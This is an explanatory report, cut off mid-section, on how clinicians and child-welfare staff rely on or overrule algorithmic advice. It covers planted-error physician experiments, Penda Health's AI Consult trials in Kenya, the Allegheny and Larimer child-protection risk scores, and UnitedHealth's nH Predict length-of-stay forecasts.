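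In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all eight, but half of the physicians believed they came from an AI and the other half believed they came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy, and the supposed source made no significant difference. Among the radiologists in the study, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times the suggestion was wrong, and another 28% rejected both wrong suggestions.

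This supports the objection, although the experiment had no group without advice and could have missed a small difference between the labels. The radiologists rated suggestions as lower in quality when they believed an AI had made them, but the wrong ones still misled them. A follow-up with only correct suggestions, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found higher accuracy when the advice was labeled as AI, so the source can matter in some conditions.

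The dispute over why doctors follow wrong advice affects which remedies make sense. If they trust machines too much, teaching them about AI's weaknesses should help. If they follow any plausible advice they can't easily check, they need a quick way to check it, such as an independent test.

An AI's mistake can affect more patients than a colleague's, even if both are equally persuasive. Doctors usually ask a colleague about a few difficult cases, after seeing the patient themselves, and they can question the answer. An AI may advise on every patient, and the same fault may affect every hospital that uses the software.

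### What planted errors cannot show

Wrong advice made up 30% of the test cases in the mammogram experiment. It made up half of the cases for the misled physicians in the AI-literacy trial, and half in the nudge and heart-sound experiments. Most systems in clinical use make fewer errors, so the results do not show whether an AI does more harm than good overall. If right advice raises accuracy by *G*, wrong advice lowers it by *L*, and the AI errs in a share *e* of cases, the average change is

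(1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*.

The same tool can appear helpful or harmful depending on how many errors the researchers include. For the written explanations in the skin study, *G* was 13.4 points and *L* was 21.1. The AI was wrong in a sixth of the cases that members of the public saw, and their accuracy rose by almost 8 points overall. If it had been wrong in half of the cases and people had reacted the same way, their accuracy would have fallen by almost 4 points.

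Doctors may respond to wrong advice differently in an experiment than in practice. If errors are more frequent in the experiment, doctors may catch a larger share of them. But they may also miss more, because they have no patient to protect and often lack information that would expose the error, such as a medical history or a physical examination. We cannot tell from the experiments which effect is stronger.

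The kind of error also matters, since planted errors, which researchers choose or write, may be easier or harder to spot than a system's own. People do not always over-rely on AI advice. The nurses' pilot study cites work by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on it. In other settings, clinicians have ignored good advice and caseworkers have resisted wrong risk scores.

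Researchers cannot ethically plant dangerous errors in the care of real patients, so in clinics they have to wait for errors to occur naturally. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and doctors follow half of those errors, a study of 1,000 patients would include only about 25 examples of over-reliance. To find them, researchers must also independently check what the right advice would have been.

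## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: warnings that follow the clinician's own decision

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, comments on a clinician's decisions only after the clinician has written them down. Doctors in the laboratory often followed wrong AI advice, but Penda's clinicians more often failed to act fully on sound warnings.

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. They treat patients of all ages for all kinds of complaints, sometimes five or six an hour, and often have no specialist to ask.

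### From a button to a background check

In the first version of the tool, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. However, some clinicians did not ask for advice when a case looked familiar, and clinicians who have overlooked something usually see no reason to ask.

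The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit automatically:

1. The clinician fills in part of the electronic record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medicines.
2. When the clinician moves to another field, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. It adds instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems.
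3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. The clinician changes the record or leaves it as it is. A change triggers a new check.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing; a tick shows that the check has finished |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | Decide whether to open the message |
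| Red | Safety-critical problem | Read a pop-up and acknowledge it before continuing |

The clinician always makes the final decision and can keep the original plan after acknowledging a red alert. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

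Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. Checking after each field gives the clinician time to form an independent judgement, as second-look prompts for radiologists do, but is early enough for the clinician to change it.

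Penda controls how serious a problem must be to trigger each colour through the wording of the tool's instructions, whereas a hospital sets a numerical cut-off for a sepsis alarm. For example, Penda made missing vital signs a reason for a red alert, but relaxed the standard for incomplete medical histories because it produced too many alerts. It also stopped the tool from asking for children's blood pressure, which its clinics do not routinely measure. Individual clinicians do not have this control over specific alerts. Kenya's medical-device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit.

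### Fewer errors in the records

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinicians access to the tool. To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated the medical history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

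The table covers March and April, after a one-month introduction. The error rates are approximate and calculated from the published reductions.

| Visits with an error in | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
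| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

By this strict standard, clinicians who had the tool still made a treatment error in half of visits. Even so, one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits is a large gain for a cheap tool.

Some of the gain may reflect better record-keeping. The physician raters saw only the record, so a clinician who asked the right questions but did not write down the answers would have scored badly. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. Two language models that rated the same kind of records found reductions in treatment errors of about 19% and 22%, larger than the physicians found. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had also checked the notes as clinicians wrote them.

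The physicians also agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, so independent confirmation was important.

### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the last check of at least one part of the record was still red. The software ran the same checks silently for clinicians without access, which gave Penda a comparison.

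At first, clinicians left 35% to 40% of visits in red whether or not they could see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them to be generally good, and began a campaign to get clinicians to use them:

- Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached others.
- Training sessions discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care.
- Managers asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some patients had already collected their medicines before the tool could comment.
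- Each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and saw how it ranked against those of their colleagues.

The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the introductory month and 13% afterwards. Coaching probably helped, but Penda was also fixing slow responses and other technical faults that month, so comparing the two periods doesn't show how much of the improvement came from coaching.

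An infant's death early in the study shows why it matters that clinicians see the alerts. The infant had vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and died after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is not known whether the clinician saw them, because the software did not yet display red alerts reliably. A young adult with chest pain also died after seeing a clinician who had no access to the tool. The tool had checked that case in the background and produced several red alerts, which were not shown to the clinician.

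Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid alerts. The share of their visits in which at least one part of the record was red when first checked fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall among clinicians without the tool. Those with the tool may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned what a record must contain to avoid a red alert.

The left-in-red rate has a weakness as a target because it counts justified rejections as failures. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep any medicine down. Clinicians who are ranked on this rate have a reason to follow the tool's advice even in such cases, which could turn under-reliance into over-reliance.

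The physicians' ratings provide an independent check on the colours. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment check ended in red, 54% where it ended in yellow and 34% where it ended in green. Red alerts therefore usually deserved attention, but a green tick did not mean the treatment was right. The colours had no clear relation to errors in the choice of tests.

### The randomised trial

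Korom and colleagues had too little follow-up data to show whether patients did better with AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested this in a trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial.

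The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a harmful prescription. Researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing who had used the tool.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
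|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the best estimate is that the tool lowered the odds of treatment failure by 23% (odds ratio 0.77), but the plausible range runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase (0.55 to 1.08). In absolute terms, the best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

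### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw percentages make the tool look slightly harmful, with odds of failure about 8% higher than without it. This is probably because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians, so each group's mix depended on where its clinicians worked. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the other group. For the Pipeline clinic, the shares were 2% and 13%.

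An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 44 of 1,400 (3.1%) | 32 of 1,400 (2.3%) |

Patients at each clinic do better with the tool, but they appear to do worse when the clinics' figures are combined, because most patients with the tool attended the clinic where failures are common. This is called Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis avoids it by accounting for differences in failure rates between clinics and between clinicians.

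This explanation works only if failure rates really differed between clinics or clinicians, which is plausible because Korom and colleagues found that error rates varied notably between clinics. The adjusted figure is the better guide, and it was the trial's main analysis. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

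### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial.

| Question | Panel's answer |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely or mostly: 91.8%. Neutral: 4.0%. Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree: 4.2% |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully: 19.5%. Partly: 57.3%. Not at all: 23.2% |
| Was the clinician's choice justified? | Yes: 28.4%. No: 71.6% |

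Outright rejections make up less than a third of the unjustified choices. Even if the panel considered all 232 rejections unjustified, it also disapproved of 484 cases in which the clinician followed the advice at least in part. In a typical case, the clinician might add a missing diagnosis to the record but not order the test that should go with it.

On these figures, clinicians fully followed at most 195 of the 918 sound alerts, so they followed at least 723 only partly or not at all. They followed unsafe advice in at most 42 cases. Under-reliance was therefore the main failure in responses to red alerts, although some partial responses may have been enough, and following one unsafe recommendation could do more harm than ignoring many good ones. The panel also worked from records, so it may have missed a clinician's reason for rejecting the advice, such as a medicine being out of stock.

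The tool's design may partly explain this pattern. In many laboratory experiments, doctors can finish a case quickly by accepting the AI's answer. At Penda, the quickest option is to acknowledge the alert and keep the existing plan. Following the advice can require reopening the notes, ordering another test and explaining a new plan to the patient.

A review of the first version seems to suggest the opposite. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians examine 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had asked for advice. Clinicians left the record unchanged in 62% of these visits. They followed 22% of the beneficial advice but 58% of the harmful advice, which suggests they were poor at telling good advice from bad.

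The comparison is less alarming than it looks, because the two percentages may reflect a preference for the original plan more than an attraction to bad advice. Beneficial advice was counted only where the clinician's own notes contained a risk, so following it meant correcting a mistake. An audit of the most serious harmful advice found that much of it failed to challenge an error or endorsed one already in the notes, so a clinician could follow it by doing nothing. Counting ignored red alerts therefore misses some over-reliance, since a clinician may take a wrong green tick as confirmation.

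Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that they doubted the first version because it sometimes recommended medicines unavailable in Kenya, departed from national guidelines or mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. They also said that slow internet connections delayed its answers. Njeri told NPR that the newer version's advice is seldom wrong but helps her only about half the time, which could contribute to alert fatigue.

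### Why better records did not produce a measurable benefit

The trial confirmed that the tool improved the records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the tool raised the odds of a better rating by about 70% each for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Bilal Mateen, a senior author, called the results "reassuring but also sobering".

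The gap exists partly because most errors have no visible consequence within two weeks. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Many common illnesses clear up even after poor treatment. If treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did, there would be two or three fewer per 1,000 patients.

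The trial was too small to detect such a change. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Under similar assumptions, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients. They estimate that a trial of hospital admissions and deaths would need over 100,000 patients.

Some benefits would also appear too late for a telephone call after 14 days to detect. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient with tonsillitis whose blood test showed anaemia that the clinician had not mentioned. After a warning, the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. Treating it could matter a great deal to the patient, but the call might not reveal any difference.

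Patients' later behaviour can also be a misleading measure of care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have wanted medicine they did not need and gone elsewhere when a clinician refused it.

Another possibility is that the records improved more than the care. The trial found no clear difference in several decisions that affect patients directly. For example, clinicians gave antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it. But these comparisons involved few patients, and the tool reduced antibiotic spending by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. Researchers can judge care separately from records by having a second clinician see the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck,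 Pless and colleagues, 2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to judge AI-assisted care plans at two clinics in Nigeria.

Prior experience may also have narrowed the difference between the groups. Penda had offered the first version to all its clinicians in 2024 and the second to about half of them until four days before the trial began, so some clinicians in the control group had probably learned from the tool. They also worked alongside colleagues who were still using it.

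Clinicians followed only some of the tool's advice, which must have reduced whatever benefit it could provide. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so it measured the tool's effect as clinicians chose to use it. It cannot show how much patients would have gained if clinicians had acted on every correct alert.

Penda could ask clinicians for a short reason whenever they leave a visit in red. Physicians could review a sample of these reasons to separate justified rejections from oversights. Penda could then rewrite the instructions behind alerts that clinicians often reject for good reason. A newer model than GPT-4o might catch more of the errors that now receive a green tick, but it would help less with ignored red alerts, since more than nine in ten were already sound.

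## Child abuse referrals in Allegheny County: when staff overrule a risk score

Penda's clinicians were usually wrong when they failed to act fully on a red alert. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also overrule their software often, but they know what the caller said, and the software lacks that evidence.

The county, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate the family. State law requires an investigation if the report, called a referral, alleges abuse. About four in five referrals raise other concerns, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. Staff decide whether to investigate these, using the tool's risk score as advice.

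### What the screener sees

After reviewing the call and the family's records, the screener runs the tool. It combines hundreds of items from county databases, such as earlier referrals, into a score from 1 to 20. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the score reflects the probability that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

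Like the sepsis score, the Allegheny score is not a probability. In a similar tool in Colorado, the predicted chance that a child will be removed from home is under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20, the top score.

The highest and lowest scores trigger a default decision. These were the county's rules in April 2024:

| Score and household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
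| 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without the number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12, with all children aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol", without the number | Do not investigate |
| Anything else | The number | None |

Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) describes an earlier version of the rules, under which a screener needed a supervisor's explicit approval to close a high-risk referral but not to investigate a low-risk one. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so it cannot influence the investigator's conclusions.

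The county can adjust specific defaults in the tool, and it has changed the cut-offs and age limits over time, partly in response to front-line staff. A screener or supervisor can change only the decision about an individual family.

### Two kinds of error

Failing to investigate may leave a child in danger, sometimes with fatal results, but investigating without cause burdens a family that did nothing wrong. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey note in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* that an investigation carries an implicit threat of removal, which can cause stress and distrust. An investigation also takes up staff time that another child may need.

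Before the county had the tool, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones without investigating. The county cites these figures as evidence of poor decisions. But the risk levels come from the tool's own model, so some of those decisions may have been sound responses to what the caller said.

### When the software showed the wrong scores

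For some time after the tool's launch, a fault caused certain database queries to return zero, so a family with a long history of referrals could appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores. The study recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. It covered 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017 in which staff had a choice.

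| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Shown 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Shown 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| Shown a default to investigate | 66% |
| Shown a default to investigate by mistake | 57% |

Staff were about twice as likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low, although they could not see the correct score. The investigations usually supported their judgement. Among the families they visited, investigators opened a case for more than half of those in the first row, compared with 15% of those in the second.

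Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the defaults shown by mistake, not much more than the 34% they overrode among all defaults. Some of the mistaken defaults may have involved families whose correct score was just below the cut-off, where an investigation was still reasonable. Needing a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged overrides.

In the laboratory, most doctors failed to notice when an AI became faulty. Allegheny's screeners did not need to notice the fault, because they could judge each family from other evidence, including the original records, which contained the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well.

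The evidence is limited because most wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so staff rarely faced a gross error. The recalculated scores could also include later changes to the records, such as a different person named as the perpetrator. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, staff would appear to have foreseen the increase. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault that produced the wrong scores.

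### What the call adds

An override is most informative when it rests on evidence the model did not use. A screener who overrides a score using only the model's records is weighing the same facts differently, and statistical models are usually better at weighing them. The model does not use what the caller says, so a child with no history will get a low score even if the caller clearly describes sexual abuse. It will also give a high score to a child with a long history when nothing the caller describes legally counts as abuse or neglect.

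The two sources can be combined using odds. Let *L* be how many times more common the caller's account is among children who are later removed than among other children. Then

odds of removal = odds from the score × *L*.

This example applies the Colorado tool's figures to two invented calls. The first child has a score of 15, which means a 14% chance of removal, or odds of 0.16. The call is alarming, with an *L* of 4, so the odds rise to 0.65, a 39% chance. The second child has a score of 20, which means a 48% chance, or odds of 0.92. The call is reassuring, with an *L* of one quarter, so the odds fall to 0.23, a 19% chance. A screener would be right to investigate the first call and not the second, even though this reverses the score's ranking.

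Overruling the score because of a call works only if the call adds information that isn't in the records. If the caller mainly describes an earlier incident that the score already reflects, a screener who rates the risk higher because of the call counts the same evidence twice.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study how they handle disagreements with the risk score. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When their decision differed from the score, they said the model gave too much weight to history and lacked context. These criticisms may be true, but caseworkers who simply preferred their own judgement could give the same reasons. Researchers need to know what happened to the children to find out whether overrides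 help.

### A randomised trial in Larimer County

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tracked children through their later hospital records. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county, which Allegheny County's 2024 report identifies as Larimer County. The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, covers 4,681 children.

Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal to foster care. The model had no access to the current allegation. Workers did not have to use the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

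The last column of the table applies the estimated effects to the results without the score.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for injury, per child | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Children in the worst 1% on an index of harm | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Investigated children found to have an injury | 6% | 11% |

Injury admissions fell by 21%, but the plausible range, calculated from the published figures, runs from 43% fewer to 2% more. The index of harm, which combines six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, improved by 0.05 standard deviations, a barely statistically significant result. The fall in the most severe cases was clearer, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that test in advance. They found no clear change in later referrals or removals, though the trial was too small to rule out a change in removals.

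Workers investigated about 30% of families at almost every score, with or without the tool. Those with the tool did not investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones, but they chose better among families with similar scores. Among children who scored 20 and whose families were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it.

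When workers saw the top score and still decided against an investigation, most of the children did not go on to suffer unusual harm. This is the most direct evidence that overrides can reflect information the score misses. The finding is tentative because few children had that score, and chance alone would produce such a difference about 7% of the time.

The score seems to have helped by changing what workers discussed. When they had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes in the family's situation. Workers may have spent less effort piecing together the family's history and more on comparing it with the call. Another investigation may do little for some high-scoring children, since 30% of those with the top score had one in the previous year.

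Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured this rule, workers who had the score did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore supports keeping people in charge but does not prove that they protect children better than the rule would.

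### Overrides and racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues compared Allegheny's decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical rule that investigated every child the tool rated high-risk. They later re-ran the analysis with better data from the county, covering 35,697 children (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*).

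| Share investigated | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Staff decisions differed much less between Black and white children than the tool's ratings did. This could be partly because, under the hypothetical rule, the county would have investigated 58% of children, while staff investigated fewer than half. But a stricter rule would also have produced a wider gap than the staff did. If the county had investigated only children whose scores triggered the default, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 percentage points.

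Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They instead compared decisions made before and after the county introduced the tool. Among children with the same score, the racial gap in investigations fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 46%, while the overall gap fell by 19%. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool.

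These findings are compatible. Staff overrides kept the gap well below what the tool alone would have produced, and the tool may have made staff more consistent between Black and white children with similar records. But a smaller gap is not an improvement if it comes from staff closing referrals for Black families who needed help. Cheng's team could not settle this by comparing accuracy, because their two analyses gave opposite results. The tool alone was more accurate than staff in the first (51.0% to 46.5%) and less accurate in the second (48.4% to 50.4%).

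In Larimer County, gaps in harm between disadvantaged groups and other children shrank by an estimated 50% to 80% when workers had the score, but these reductions could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a software error. The score also seemed to remove a large racial gap in investigations of low-scoring children, but the groups compared were small because only 170 children in the trial were Black.

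Overrides can also introduce bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap. In Allegheny, they found no sign that staff followed the default less often for one race or for families in richer neighbourhoods. A county that allows overrides should check for bias regularly, because the result can change when the staff do.

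### Families whose outcomes nobody sees

The county learns much less about families it does not investigate. Suppose staff override the default and do not investigate 30 families, and the county later removes a child from one of them. Staff may also have been wrong about some of the other 29. Removal normally follows an investigation, so a child could be in danger in a family that nobody visited. For the same reason, investigating a family can make a prediction of removal come true.

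Hospital records partly solve this problem because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated, but they miss neglect and injuries that never reach a hospital. A fall in admissions could also mean that families avoided hospitals, but Grimon and Mills found no significant fall in hospital visits overall.

Before-and-after comparisons can also mix the tool's effect with the effects of other changes. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), a summary of a Stanford evaluation, reports that children had fewer repeat referrals and removals after the tool was introduced. The full evaluation, also published by the department, warns that the tool's effect cannot be fully separated from the effects of COVID-19 or of policy changes made at the same time.

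### Removal is not the same as harm

The tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, which is an imperfect measure of harm to the child. Some harmed children stay at home, and a court may remove children who would have been safe there. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes the concern that past over-surveillance of some families is built into such tools. A family that the county has often investigated has a longer record, which can raise its score and lead to another investigation.

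The Larimer trial partly answers this objection. Higher scores there were also associated with more hospital visits linked to maltreatment in every main demographic group, so the score does carry information about harm. The score still does not show which children an investigation would help. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, blurs the distinction by describing the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

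Default investigations seem to help some children. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey compared children on either side of a threshold for default investigation and found that those just above it had fewer injuries and more preventive care over the next two months. Overriding a default can therefore leave a child less protected. But in Larimer County, Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring workers to investigate the highest-scoring referrals would have added little, because workers who saw the score already found most of the children at risk. A default may matter most where staff would otherwise overlook these children.

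### Learning from overrides

Oregon stopped using a similar tool, and California abandoned plans for one, partly over concerns about racial equity. Allegheny County's website still described its tool as in use in September 2026.

The county's screeners have had little chance to learn which of their overrides were right. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that, before the tool was introduced, screeners almost never found out what happened to a family after their decision. Kawakami and colleagues, whose interviews are summarised in the county's 2024 report, found that screeners also did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some felt pressured to follow the tool. The county said it planned better training and individual feedback on overrides that improve or weaken decisions.

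Useful feedback would need to include the families that staff chose not to investigate. The county could link referrals to hospital records, as Grimon and Mills did, which would not require any more home visits. It could also ask staff to record what the caller said that led them to overrule the score. If several screeners gave the same reason and the children did well, the county could change the default for similar referrals.

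## Predicted lengths of care in Medicare plans: a right to overrule without the authority to use it

Allegheny's staff often overrule their risk score, and the county lets them. Clinicians who review nursing-facility stays for UnitedHealth, the largest seller of private Medicare plans in the United States, are also allowed to depart from a computer's forecast. But a lawsuit alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who did.

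Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. More than half of its members are in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member. The insurer must cover what traditional Medicare covers, but it keeps more of the money when members use less care. After a stroke or a fall, a patient may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing and rehabilitation. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), such a stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of care at home.

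nH Predict forecasts how much of this care a patient will need by comparing the patient with similar past patients. Its developer, naviHealth, began reviewing care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, as Becker's' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports. In one case in the Senate report, the tool forecast 16.6 days for a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day.

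### Who makes the decision

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes two groups of reviewers. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities and may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot determine that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians, reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

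The company calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan ahead. It has also described the tool as "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In a 2024 court filing, the company denied using nH Predict at all. It presumably meant that it didn't use the tool to make coverage decisions, since its 2026 filing describes how coordinators use it.

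Even if only physicians may deny care, the forecast can influence which cases they review and when. A coordinator under pressure to keep stays close to the forecast could refer patients to a medical director just as their predicted days run out. Patients with longer forecasts would not face that review until later.

### The individual patient's circumstances

Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, applied this requirement to AI in a February 2024 memo. As quoted in the Senate report, CMS said that AI may "assist" in predicting a length of stay, but that decisions on medical necessity must rest on "the individual patient's circumstances".

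If a patient's forecast is 17 days, an insurer could reasonably use it to schedule a review on day 15. It could not end coverage on day 17 just because similar patients had usually gone home by then. It would have to show that this patient no longer met Medicare's criteria, for example because they no longer needed daily skilled care. Under rules that took effect in 2024, an insurer that refuses care in one type of facility must likewise find that the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting.

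The Senate report criticises CMS for not explaining how insurers should keep a forecast from influencing the reviewer's judgement of the patient. A forecast can have this influence because the criteria allow reviewers to disagree about whether someone still needs daily skilled care. A reviewer who has seen a forecast of 17 days may read an ambiguous note on day 17 as a sign of recovery.

### The alleged 1% target

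The most serious allegation about management pressure comes from the health news outlet STAT. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), written by a critic of the insurance industry, summarises STAT's reporting that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the complaint cites STAT for the claim that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who did not follow the model.

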